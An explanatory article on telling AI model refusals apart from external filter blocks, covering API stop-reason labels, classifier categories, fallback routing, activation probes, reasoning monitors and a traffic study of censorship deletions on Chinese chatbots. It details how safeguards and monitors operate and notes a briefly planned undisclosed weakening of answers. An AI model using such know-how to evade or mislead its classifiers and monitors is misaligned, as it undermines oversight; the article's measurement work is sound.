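# How outsiders tell whether a refusal came from an AI model or from an external filter

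## Where a refusal can come from

Companies that make AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train the underlying language models, the programs that generate the text, to decline certain requests. Many companies also run separate filters, which can block a request or withhold an answer regardless of what the model would have written. Someone reading a refusal often can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

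The chat site of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, declines to answer when asked in Chinese what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The refusal appears where an answer would, with no warning banner or pop-up, and could easily be mistaken for the model's own sentence. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put this question and 79 others to five Chinese chatbots in March 2025 and recorded the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers. Only the traffic showed that DeepSeek's server had sent an error code for filtered content and no generated text.

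A model refusal is one that the language model itself generates. A filter block is a refusal caused by a component outside the model, which stops the request or withholds the answer. DeepSeek's reply was a filter block, although it looked like the model's own text.

### The path of a request

A request starts in an app, or in a program that uses a company's API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model). The model usually receives more than the user typed, because the app adds the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps files, saved memories or search results. The operator, meaning whoever built the app, often puts a system prompt before all this, with instructions that the user usually doesn't see. Some requests fail at this stage for routine reasons, such as a malformed file or a usage limit, and the user gets an error message. The system prompt is text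 for the model to follow and can't block a request by itself, so if it forbids a topic, the refusal comes later and in the model's words.

The input filter comes next and checks the request before the model answers. It is often a safety classifier, a program (often a smaller language model) that scores text for prohibited content. The filter can check more than the user's latest message. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, runs classifiers on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, they cover everything the model reads, including memory, web search results and files. A sentence from a web page the user never saw can therefore set off the filter.

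Services differ in what they show the user after blocking an input. Ablove and colleagues found that Alibaba's chatbot Qwen showed a security warning, while ByteDance's Doubao printed "Sorry, I can't answer your question" in the chat. Baidu's chatbot suggested a change of topic. These are canned messages, fixed texts that a service shows in place of an answer. Users can tell from the wording of Qwen's warning that it came from a filter. Doubao's sentence resembles what a model might write, although it came with a pop-up suggesting another subject.

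Services that search the web before answering can also apply a filter after the search results come back, so a question that passes the input filter might still be blocked. Kimi, a chatbot from the startup Moonshot AI, made 31.5% of its blocks at this stage, before the first word of an answer.

If nothing has intervened, the model generates its reply. Its tendency to refuse comes from training. Developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then use reinforcement learning, in which they reward preferred replies, to make its behaviour fit their rules. A model refusal reaches the screen the same way as any other answer. It may give reasons or offer to help with part of the task. Because generation involves chance, a second attempt may get different wording or even an answer.

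The output filter checks that answer during or after generation. Most chat apps stream the answer, sending it to the user piece by piece while the model is still generating it, so a filter that waited for the complete text would act after the user had read most of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers deal with this problem. Their earlier system paired an input classifier with an output classifier that scored the growing answer without seeing the question. Its successor, called an exchange classifier, first scores the prompt alone and then scores each new batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) together with the conversation that led to it. Because one component now does the work of both filters, an outsider who has established that a filter acted may still not know whether the question or the answer triggered it.

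In their conference slides, Ablove and colleagues follow a request for information about mass surveillance in China through most of these stages. The server fetches pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review, streams several sentences about cameras and the policing of Xinjiang, and then sends an error. The model had complied, but the final screen shows the user a warning about inappropriate output and none of its answer.

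A refusal can also come from the web page that displays the answer. In blocked cases, Baidu's server still sent the complete answer to the user's browser, but the page showed only a fragment, sometimes a word or two.

These observations all date from one week in March 2025. The companies have changed their services since then, but the order of the stages still holds.

### Anthropic's three kinds of refusal

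For Claude, outsiders don't have to reconstruct the categories from network traffic. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for developers, lists three ways in which the API declines a request:

- Classifier refusals occur when a safety classifier detects a policy violation during streaming. The API then gives "refusal" as the stop reason, the field that records why generation ended.
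- Validation errors occur when the input fails a check, including a copyright check. The API returns an error with a code of 400.
- Model refusals occur when Claude itself declines. They arrive as ordinary text.

In this API, the stop reason "refusal" marks a filter block, while a refusal that Claude writes counts as a normal answer. A developer who searched the logs for "refusal" to measure Claude's caution would therefore count filter blocks instead.

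Validation errors are harder to classify under the two definitions. A formatting error isn't a refusal in any useful sense, but a failed copyright check is a filter block, because a component outside the model stopped the request over its content. The same error code can also mean different things at different companies. In March 2025, Qwen's input filter also returned a 400 error, but it meant that the question was politically sensitive.

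### Borderline cases

A shop might run a support assistant whose system prompt limits it to discussing orders. If a customer asks about tax law and the assistant declines, that is a model refusal, because the model generated the text. But the rule came from the shop, and the same model without the system prompt would probably have answered. The only trained behaviour the refusal shows is following the operator's instructions. An outsider who can't see the system prompt may easily mistake the shop's policy for the developer's.

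OpenAI has built something similar at the level of the account. It reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it trained the model to refuse more readily for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Some process outside the model picks the accounts, but the model itself refuses, so these are also model refusals by the definitions above. Astra can therefore refuse one person and answer another who sent the identical request, without any filter acting on either.

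A harder case is a classifier that works on the model's own internals. While a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, at every token. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe, a very small classifier, to estimate from these numbers whether an exchange is harmful. In its simplest form the probe computes

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers average the score over a run of consecutive tokens before applying σ, so that one stray value doesn't condemn a whole answer.

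In the finished system described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. A hit on the first screening alone therefore doesn't cause a refusal. In a trial on live traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. OpenAI also added classifiers on activations with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

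A block of this sort counts as a filter block because a separate component, with its own training data and threshold, makes the decision. The model may have been halfway through a helpful answer at the time. The block is less purely external than one from a list of forbidden words, since the component uses evidence from inside the model, and retraining the model could presumably change which requests get blocked.

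Fallback also makes it harder to tell where a refusal came from. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the app often passes the request to a different model, which answers instead. For example, certain cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 go to the older Opus 4.8, but attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked with no fallback. When a second model answers, the app shows a notice and labels the reply with that model's name. The second model has its own safeguards, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers the case where every model in the chain declines.

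Now suppose that Opus 4.8 receives the request and writes a polite refusal. A filter blocked the request to Opus 5, and then Opus 4.8 itself refused, but a reader who missed the notice would attribute the refusal to Opus 5. The reader could make the same mistake about later replies, because the app stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. This shouldn't affect most conversations. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that, in early data for another model, Fable 5, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback.

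A model can refuse by ending the conversation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in August 2025 (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude is supposed to use it only after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. The user can then send no more messages in that conversation, but can start a new one or edit an earlier message. The app's software locks the chat, but this counts as a model refusal because the model triggers the lock.

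A filter can pause a conversation too. If a Claude user has turned off automatic switching, a request that would have triggered a switch pauses the chat instead. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. When the monitor pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the action before continuing, while in the API the task ends. A locked or paused conversation is therefore weak evidence of where a refusal came from until one reads the accompanying notice.

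One safeguard was designed to weaken answers rather than refuse requests. In the safety report for Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user or switching models. The company soon called this the wrong trade-off, in a statement Willison also reproduced, and began visibly sending such requests to Opus 4.8. Under the original design, a user's only evidence of the safeguard would have been a worse answer, and testers who count refusals would have missed it.

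### Why the origin matters

People study refusals to learn how a developer has trained its model, but filter blocks are poor evidence of that. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, a program separate from the model, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A tester who had attributed every blocked biology question to Fable 5 itself would have wrongly concluded in August that the model had become far more permissive.

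A refusal written by the model also shows little about the filters, except that none of them stopped the request before the model replied. The output filter has only the refusal to check, so nobody learns what it would have done with a real answer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity tests built from jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company presents this as a result of training the model. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining requests OpenAI's classifiers would have caught.

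The source of a refusal also affects what users can do about it. If a classifier blocks a harmless question, the user may get an answer from another model, or may need to remove a file that triggered the classifier. Arguing with the chatbot about its values won't help, since the model may never have received the question.

Outsiders mostly infer where a refusal came from using indirect signs, which vary widely in strength. A sign's strength can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if a filter blocked the request than if the model refused it. Similarly, if a colleague carries a wet umbrella on 60 of every 100 rainy mornings and on 2 of every 100 dry ones, the wet umbrella has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of rain.

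## Labels in the API response

Users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex may see "This content can't be shown" after a request fails a safety check. OpenAI says such notices come from automated systems, but the message doesn't name the check that failed. Developers who use a model through an API get more information, because each response has separate fields that usually give the stop reason, the name of the model that answered and a token count along with the text. Some providers also use these fields to record that a filter acted, but an app can hide all of the fields from its users.

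### A blocked request to Claude

Anthropic gives developers an example of a request to Fable 5 that a safety classifier blocks before the model has produced any output. The response has these features:

- The HTTP status, a web server's code for how a request went, is 200, which means success.
- The stop reason is "refusal".
- The content field, which would hold the answer, is empty.
- The usage record shows 412 input tokens and 0 output tokens.
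- A details field names a policy category, here "cyber", and gives a one-sentence explanation.

A model refusal arrives as ordinary text, so the content field contains Claude's sentences and the output token count includes them. The stop reason should be "end_turn", which marks a response that Claude finished naturally. The details field is null.

The output token count is especially useful because even a two-sentence refusal takes a few dozen tokens, so a refusal with no output tokens can't be text that the model wrote. An empty content field alone is weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty responses of two or three tokens that Claude sometimes returns after receiving the result of a tool such as a calculator. These responses have the stop reason "end_turn" and don't involve a filter.

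A classifier can also stop an answer midway. The content field then holds the start of the answer and the output count is above zero, but the stop reason is still "refusal". A program that stores only the text saves the fragment without this label, because in a stream the stop reason is null at first and arrives in a later event. Monitoring that looks for errors also misses these blocks because each one counts as a success. In batch jobs, Anthropic lists a blocked item as "succeeded".

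In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), a blocked turn can end with the stop reason "end_turn", so Anthropic tells developers to check the details field as well. That field can also be null on a blocked turn, so a developer who checks only one of the two will miss some blocks.

By November 2026 the API had five named categories:

| Category | What the request could do | Charge if blocked before any output |
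|---|---|---|
| cyber | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply | Yes |
| general_harms | Fall under another area of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic warns that harmless security, biology and machine learning work can trigger these classifiers, so a category identifies the policy area the classifier reported but is weak evidence of what the user intended. It also doesn't show whether the request or the answer triggered the classifier. If the block came before any output, the trigger was probably the request or something else the model was given to read.

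### What a null category leaves undecided

Some classifier refusals have a null category, which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value for refusals that don't fit a named category. By this description, a null category still indicates a filter block but doesn't identify its subject.

However, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in an earlier Anthropic guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both carry the stop reason "refusal". They tell developers to check the category to see which classifier acted, and to treat a missing details field as a generic refusal. If they are right, a refusal with a null category might be Claude's own.

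The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how this disagreement is resolved. If every refusal, whether from the model or a filter, carried "refusal", the stop reason would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and an outsider could learn nothing about the refusal's origin from it. If only classifiers produce it, the stop reason is nearly conclusive evidence that the refusal came from a filter.

Elsewhere, Anthropic's wording is loose about whether Claude or a filter produces the "refusal" value. *Stop reasons and fallback* describes "refusal" as Claude declining to respond, but later attributes the value to safety classifiers. Sample code in *Stop reasons* prints "The model declined this request" whenever the value appears. In October 2025, Anthropic described the value as Claude refusing over safety concerns, but in the same passage referred readers to an article on the API's safety filters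 for more about these refusals.

The classifier reading has better support. Anthropic's guide to streaming refusals describes a separate response format for model refusals, and its current reference material on fallback consistently links the stop reason to classifiers. The guide by Bricken and colleagues is a tutorial dated 9 June 2026, from the launch of one model. Its sentence may be a mistake or may describe behaviour Anthropic has since changed.

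The output token count resolves many of the doubtful cases. If the category is null and there are zero output tokens, something stopped the request before the model wrote anything, so on either account a filter blocked it. If the content field holds half of a helpful answer, a filter cut it off. But if the stop reason is "refusal", the category is null and the text is a complete, polite refusal, the labels don't show whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

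A developer could easily test part of this by running the earlier shop assistant on Claude and asking it about tax law. Safety classifiers shouldn't block the question, so a refusal should come from the model and be labeled "end_turn". The test wouldn't cover refusals on safety grounds, which Bricken and colleagues had in mind. Those are harder to isolate, because the general_harms category now covers the rest of the usage policy and a classifier might have acted first in any given case.

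### Traces of fallback

In the API, developers decide whether a blocked request can fall back to another model. They can use the model Anthropic recommends for the category or choose up to three themselves. Only a classifier refusal triggers a fallback. The API returns rate-limit and server errors to the developer unchanged. A fallback is therefore evidence that a filter blocked the request to the first model, even if the developer receives a good answer.

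The response's model field names the model that produced the returned message. A marker in the content records which model declined, which one took over, and the category of the refusal. The usage record lists each attempt separately. In Anthropic's example, it shows 535 input tokens and no output tokens for Fable 5, and 412 input and 264 output tokens for Opus 4.8.

A developer can use these traces to tell when a classifier blocked one model and the fallback model then refused. The marker shows the filter block, and "end_turn" with text from the fallback model shows the model refusal. If classifiers block every model in the chain, the response ends with "refusal". The fallback model's name in the usage record doesn't by itself mean that the model answered.

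If a classifier stops Fable 5 after, say, 180 tokens and the developer has streaming turned off, the API drops those tokens from the content and puts the marker first, so the block appears to have come before any output. Only the usage record still shows that Fable 5 had begun to write. This matters to anyone studying how Fable 5 was trained, because the model had probably started to answer.

As in Anthropic's apps, later turns can skip the first model. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends further requests in the conversation straight to the fallback model if they allow fallback. No model has declined in such a turn, so the content has no marker. The usage record has an entry for the fallback model but none for the model the developer requested.

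Testers can avoid crediting these replies to the wrong model by checking the model field on every turn. They can also avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each question. This works only if the new conversations don't repeat the old text, because the API recognises a conversation by a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of its opening part. The routing is also unreliable by design, and Anthropic warns that the API may switch back to the requested model at any time.

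If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API skips it and returns the first model's refusal, along with the name of a model to try directly. A request refused during heavy traffic could therefore be answered later, even though neither the classifier nor the models have changed. Replies from the fallback model also take longer because the declined attempt comes first.

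### OpenAI's labels

OpenAI's main chat interface has separate places for the two kinds of refusal. According to OpenAI's *Chat*, the finish reason is "content_filter" if OpenAI's content filters omitted content. The "refusal" field holds the refusal message "generated by the model". In the newer Responses interface, OpenAI lists "content_filter" as one reason a response may be incomplete.

The refusal field came with Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the model answer in a fixed format, such as a form. A refusal usually won't fit that format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* presents the field as a way for programs to detect that the model has generated a refusal instead of an answer in the required format.

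The documentation is inconsistent here too. The main text of OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* attributes the field to the model, but a comment in the sample code attributes it to "the OpenAI safety system". The next comment refers to an explanation the model generated. The sample then handles "content_filter" as a separate case, so the field most likely holds model refusals and the comment uses "safety system" loosely.

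The interface also has a field for the log probabilities of the refusal's tokens. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token before choosing it. A stored sentence inserted by a filter has no log probabilities of its own, so if a refusal comes with them, a language model almost certainly generated the text.

A null refusal field is much weaker evidence. In a forum thread titled *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a developer complained that the field stayed empty when the model declined. Another user reproduced the problem, with the model putting "I'm sorry…" in an ordinary field of the form. One record in the thread has only a word count of 0 as its answer. When a model has to enter a number, it may have no way to refuse except to enter a useless one.

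OpenAI also returns error codes when it blocks requests, and these can result from an account's earlier requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that, for most API customers, the error "cyber_policy" means that suspicious traffic has exceeded a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily revoked access to certain models, so the request that gets the error may be harmless. If the developer doesn't send a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation, so one person's requests can cause another person's to fail.

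For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, the same code can also apply to a single request, and the error can arrive partway through a streamed response. These customers can't tell from the code alone whether the current request or earlier traffic caused the block.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a comparable system that began with GPT-5 and covers risky biology and chemistry. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI answers all of a user's later GPT-5 requests with an "identifier blocked" error. As a milder measure, it holds back the streamed response while it runs further checks, and sends no tokens if a check fails. Both are filter blocks because the model didn't decide them. But a tester who sends many dangerous prompts from one account may eventually be measuring the effect of the account's record rather than of the prompts.

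Developers who want to tell an input block from an output block can request moderation results, in which a moderation model scores the input and the output by category. A high input score makes an input block more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the scores describe the text and don't record what stopped the response.

### Other providers and the software in between

*Provider safety-filtered LLM responses can still trigger tool execution loops* (2026), a user's bug report for ByteDance's open-source agent software DeerFlow, lists Moonshot's and Google's labels second-hand. According to the report, Moonshot uses "content_filter" for content omitted because of filtering, and Google uses "SAFETY" and related values when its Gemini API ends an answer on safety grounds.

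| API | Field and value for a block | Separates input from output blocks? | Separates blocks from model refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Messages | stop_reason: refusal | Only indirectly, by whether any output preceded the block | Yes in the current reference pages, no in the June 2026 guide |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | finish_reason: content_filter | No, though optional moderation scores cover each | Yes, the refusal field is for the model's own refusals |
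| OpenAI, Responses | incomplete_details.reason: content_filter | No, though optional moderation scores cover each | Yes, refusals are a separate type of content |
| OpenAI, errors | code: cyber_policy | No, and earlier traffic may be the cause | Yes, the error replaces the model's answer or interrupts it |
| Moonshot | finish_reason: content_filter | Not by this value | Yes, if model refusals arrive as ordinary text |
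| Google, Gemini | finishReason: SAFETY | The value marks an answer that was ended | Yes, if model refusals arrive as ordinary text |

Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock sell access to models that other companies developed, and can apply their own filters. A blocked request there may reflect the host's rules, even if the model's developer would have allowed it.

Software between the provider and the user often translates the labels. *StopReason*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework Strands Agents, lists "contentFiltered" for content that safety mechanisms filtered, "guardrailIntervened" for a guardrail policy that stopped generation, and "refusal" for a streaming classifier that intervened. These labels preserve useful distinctions. The definition of "refusal" matches the reading of Anthropic's label as a sign that a classifier intervened, but the framework's developers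 probably took the definition from Anthropic, so it hardly counts as independent support.

OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, merges several kinds of error into one code in its version of the Responses interface. OpenRouter's *Error handling* gives the example of "invalid_prompt", which covers both an invalid request and a conversation that is too long. OpenRouter adds a field with the precise error type, but a developer who reads only the code might easily take it for a judgement on the prompt's content.

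In 2025 DigitalOcean, a cloud company with an API modelled on OpenAI's, listed only three finish reasons: a natural stop, the length limit and a tool call. None of these indicated a filter, so the lack of a filter label on such a service is not evidence that the model refused.

The DeerFlow report describes software that received a label and ignored it. In May 2026 the user asked an agent running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to summarise the week's political and economic news. The agent searched the web and began to write the summary. From then on, the model's replies kept coming back with the label "content_filter", each containing a command to save a file or run code. DeerFlow ran the commands anyway. The saved summaries all broke off in about the same place, in an entry on Donald Trump's visit to China. The agent kept trying other ways to write the file until the user cancelled the run.

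This would have looked like a clumsy model to someone watching the screen, but the user found the cause in the stored record of the run. Under the proposed fix, DeerFlow would discard such commands and show an explanation in the assistant's message. That would stop the loop, but the explanation would appear where a model's reply normally does, even though neither Kimi nor Moonshot had written it. The proposal sensibly keeps the original finish reason in the logs.

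### Changes over time

Labels are the most direct evidence, because the provider knows which component acted and outsiders have to infer it. But outsiders can't inspect the classifier, so they have to trust the provider's labels. A provider can also choose to leave an intervention unlabelled, as Anthropic at first planned to do with its limits on frontier-model work in Fable 5. The same label can also mean different things in logs from different months.

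In October 2025 Anthropic's documentation of "refusal" had no details field or categories. Its examples used Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, that model's filters were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though encoded data and even git commit hashes (strings of letters and digits that identify versions of software) could trigger them. By June 2026 Fable 5 had categories for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract reasoning. The November list adds competing AI models and general harms. If a developer's logs show more refusals in late 2026 than in 2025, the cause may be wider filters rather than a change in how readily Claude itself refuses.

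In June, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Anthropic didn't charge for input tokens when a classifier blocked a request before any output, so an uncharged request was a good sign of a filter block. By November, Anthropic was charging for such blocks in three of the five categories, where it measures few false positives, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. A blocked biology question now costs money, as a model refusal does. The usage record shows token counts whether or not Anthropic charges for them, so the difference appears only on the bill. When a block comes midway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the output already sent.

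Fallbacks have become easier to detect over the same period. In June the marker listed the two models but not the reason for the switch, and by November it included the category. Streaming responses changed more. If a classifier blocked Fable 5 before any output in June, the stream began with the fallback model's answer. Bricken and colleagues called this retry invisible and recommended the usage record as the reliable check. In the November version, the marker comes first in the stream. A missing marker in a stream saved in June therefore doesn't show that the requested model answered.

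OpenAI has revised its labels too. In May 2026, the error object in *Cancel a response*, part of OpenAI's API reference, had two fields, a code and a message. By November it had five, including one named "misalignment". The May version listed 18 possible codes. OpenAI's list for a beta version of the interface has 19, and the added code appears to be "bio_policy". A program written in May might treat that code as an unknown error.

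A provider may also start intervening before every app can notify users. When OpenAI began rerouting some flagged requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to a different model, only the latest alpha version of its command-line tool displayed a notice. OpenAI promised in *Cyber Safety* to add the notice to all other clients within a few days. Until then, people using those clients could have judged GPT-5.3-Codex by the other model's replies.

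## Answers that appear and are then removed

People who use a chatbot through its app can't read the labels in the API response, but they can sometimes see a filter block an answer. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025), published in January, describes what happened when DeepSeek's app and website were asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The company's R1 model began writing about the 1989 massacre, then the answer disappeared and a canned message replaced it: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." A question about the suppression of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region, produced several paragraphs on human rights violations before the same message replaced them. Many social media users reported similar deletions, and The Guardian published *Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek censors itself realtime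 users report* (2025) on 28 January.

Removing an answer that has already appeared on the screen takes software outside the model. A language model generates an answer one token at a time and can't take back a token that the service has already sent. It can start refusing partway through, but its earlier sentences stay on the screen. A deletion followed by a refusal is therefore among the strongest signs of a filter block that an ordinary user can see.

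The deleted text also shows that R1 described the massacre, at least in that attempt, so it would be wrong to conclude from the final screen that DeepSeek had trained it to refuse.

### How a streamed answer disappears

A visible deletion takes six steps:

1. The user's browser sends the question, and the server opens a connection that stays open while the model generates its answer.
2. The server sends the answer in small chunks. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen about the causes of the Opium Wars, one chunk held the words "The Opium" and the next held "Wars were".
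3. The web page adds each chunk to the text on the screen.
4. An output filter checks the growing answer at the same time.
5. If the filter flags the text, the server stops sending the answer and sends a signal instead, such as an error code.
6. The page responds to the signal by removing the answer and showing a canned message.

The user can read the answer until the last step. By then the server has already sent the text to the user's computer and can't take it back. The page can hide the text, but anyone who recorded the traffic still has a copy.

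A company can avoid visible deletions by checking the text before sending it. Microsoft's Azure filter is a set of classifiers that work alongside the model and, according to Microsoft, check both the prompt and the answer. By default, Azure holds part of the answer in a buffer, checks it and then releases it. Azure also offers asynchronous filtering, which sends the text immediately while the filter runs in parallel. Microsoft says the filter's signal can lag behind the text by up to about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 English words. When it introduced this option, Microsoft warned that users might see harmful passages that the default design would have stopped.

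With buffering, the user never sees the rejected passage, and the answer stops early or never arrives. So a chatbot whose answers never vanish may still have an output filter that checks every word. DeepSeek's deletions fit the asynchronous design, although its system may differ from Microsoft's in other ways.

Not every filter block on DeepSeek involves a deletion. For Hong Kong Free Press' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025), reporters asked DeepSeek about the 1989 protests in the same week as Meyer's article and got the same canned message. Their report presents it as a plain reply and doesn't mention any text appearing first. Because they asked directly about the protests, while Meyer asked about the landmark, their question may have triggered the input filter before the model produced anything. Alternatively, some text may have appeared and nobody noticed.

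### Comparing the traffic with the screen

Reports like these depend on somebody watching at the right moment. Ablove and colleagues avoided that problem by recording everything the services sent. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they put each of the 240 versions to DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Doubao and Baidu-Chat five times per service, for a total of 6,000 exchanges.

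A program typed each question into the service's ordinary web page, one character at a time, and saved the reply the page displayed. It opened a new chat for every question so earlier questions couldn't influence the answer. Web search was on throughout. Meanwhile, the researchers decrypted the traffic to and from their own browser, reassembled the answer from its chunks and compared it with the saved reply. They had run smaller tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan that February and found the same blocking methods there.

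The program alone would have missed the deletions, because it saved the page only after the reply had finished. Any automated test that collects only final replies has the same serious weakness. It records a deleted answer as a refusal, which the testers may then attribute to the model.

When Qwen was asked "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent two complete sentences that named Xi Jinping and described his position. The screen instead showed an error message warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

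The services differed widely in how many questions they blocked and in how easily an outsider could detect it:

| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Share of blocks made during the answer | Sign of such a block in the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 79% | No error; the server sends the full answer but the page shows only part |
| Kimi | 117 | 53% | An error that names a content filter |
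| DeepSeek | 88 | 62% | The finish reason "content_filter" |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% | The error "data-inspection-failed", with the stage given as "output" |
| Doubao | 14 | 11% | No error; a stock refusal ends the answer and a pop-up appears |

Counting the questions that a service blocked at least once makes an inconsistent filter look stricter than a consistent one. DeepSeek blocked 88 questions at least once and Qwen blocked 62, but each service blocked about 19% of its 1,200 exchanges. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once and 42% of its exchanges.

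### Where the blocks occurred

All five services blocked some questions on input and some answers during generation. Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek also blocked exchanges after the search results arrived but before the answer began. Only Baidu-Chat announced its search terms and then stopped without sending any results, which it did 38 times.

When Kimi blocked an exchange after a search, its server sent an instruction to remove the search material, followed by the filter error. A vanishing list of sources is therefore a sign of a filter, but it doesn't show that the model had started to answer.

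Searching seems to have affected how often DeepSeek deleted its answers. Excluding input blocks, DeepSeek blocked 73.5% of answers during generation when it had completed a search, and 11.7% when it had skipped the search. Of the 33 exchanges in which it retrieved a Wikipedia page, it blocked 27 during the answer. The model may have written more freely about forbidden subjects after retrieving foreign sources. But DeepSeek chose when to search, did so in only about 15% of cases, and may have searched mostly on questions that were already more sensitive. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

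The filters often acted late. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the part of a blocked answer that reached the browser was on average nearly as long as a complete answer. Kimi's blocked answers were noticeably shorter than its complete ones. DeepSeek's and Qwen's deleted answers are more useful than Kimi's for studying the models because they show most of what the model would have said.

The lack of a deletion is only weak evidence that the model itself refused. About 38% of DeepSeek's blocks came before the answer, so there was no answer to delete, and a model refusal almost never comes with a deletion. Seeing no deletion therefore raises the odds of a model refusal by a factor of at most 2.6 (1/0.38). The true factor is smaller, because the text of a blocked answer was visible only some of the time and users can miss it. These numbers apply to politically sensitive questions in March 2025. The lack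 of a deletion would be even weaker evidence on a service that buffers its answers.

### Explicit and implicit signals

The researchers could identify filtering fairly easily on DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi because their servers sent explicit errors. A normal DeepSeek answer ended with the finish reason "stop", and a blocked one with "content_filter". Qwen's error also showed whether the input or the output had been blocked, so an outsider with access to the traffic could tell which without reading the text.

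Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such errors, so the researchers had to combine several clues. On Doubao they looked for a stock refusal that arrived all at once, together with a pop-up suggesting a new topic. The pop-up came over a separate connection that identified the conversation but not the question, so they had to match each pop-up to its question themselves. Doubao's traffic also had a numeric risk field, which was 1, 5, 6 or 13 for every block. Baidu-Chat's traffic had a field called "isSafe", which was normally 0 or 1, and a value of 2 coincided with the pop-up.

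These readings are less certain than those based on an explicit error. The researchers inferred what each field meant from the cases in which it appeared, and a company can change an internal number without notice.

A pop-up doesn't prove that an answer was blocked. Baidu-Chat sometimes suggested a change of topic but left the full answer on the screen. Qwen's answer also stayed intact in some cases where a warning about sensitive data flashed up. The error in Qwen's traffic came from the page's separate request to the server for follow-up questions to suggest to the user.

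### The hardest cases

Ablove and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's input blocks look the same on screen as model refusals and as output blocks whose text has already disappeared. They counted 230 filter blocks on DeepSeek and 36 replies in which the model itself declined, so filters caused about 86% of the refusals. However, they had chosen their questions to trigger censorship, and more ordinary questions would probably give a different split.

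Doubao's output blocks are harder to recognize because the refusal arrives in the same stream as the answer. The model produces most of an answer, then the text breaks off and the stock sentence "Sorry, I can't answer your question" appears. On screen, only a pop-up distinguishes this from a normal reply. Someone who copied the chat into a file would lose the pop-up and could reasonably think the model had declined. Such cases were rare, since Doubao blocked only 14 of the 240 questions, mostly on input.

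When Baidu-Chat blocks an answer, the result may not look like a refusal. In their slides, Ablove and colleagues show an answer about Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution. The server sent around 250 words, with sections on society, education and the consolidation of Mao's power. The page showed only the first sentence, 28 words about China's transformation into a modern industrial civilisation. That sentence is complete and rather flattering, so a reader would see a short, bland answer and might blame the model for leaving out the rest.

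The text received is a better guide to how the model behaves, while the text displayed is better for studying what the public can learn from the service. A study of political bias that used only the text on Baidu-Chat's screen would mix the model's behavior with the effects of removing answers.

### Deletions that don't happen again

On DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, a question that triggered the input filter once generally triggered it in all five runs. Qwen made 165 input blocks on 33 questions, exactly five each. All four services blocked "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both forms of Chinese. The phrase is a coded reference to 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen crackdown.

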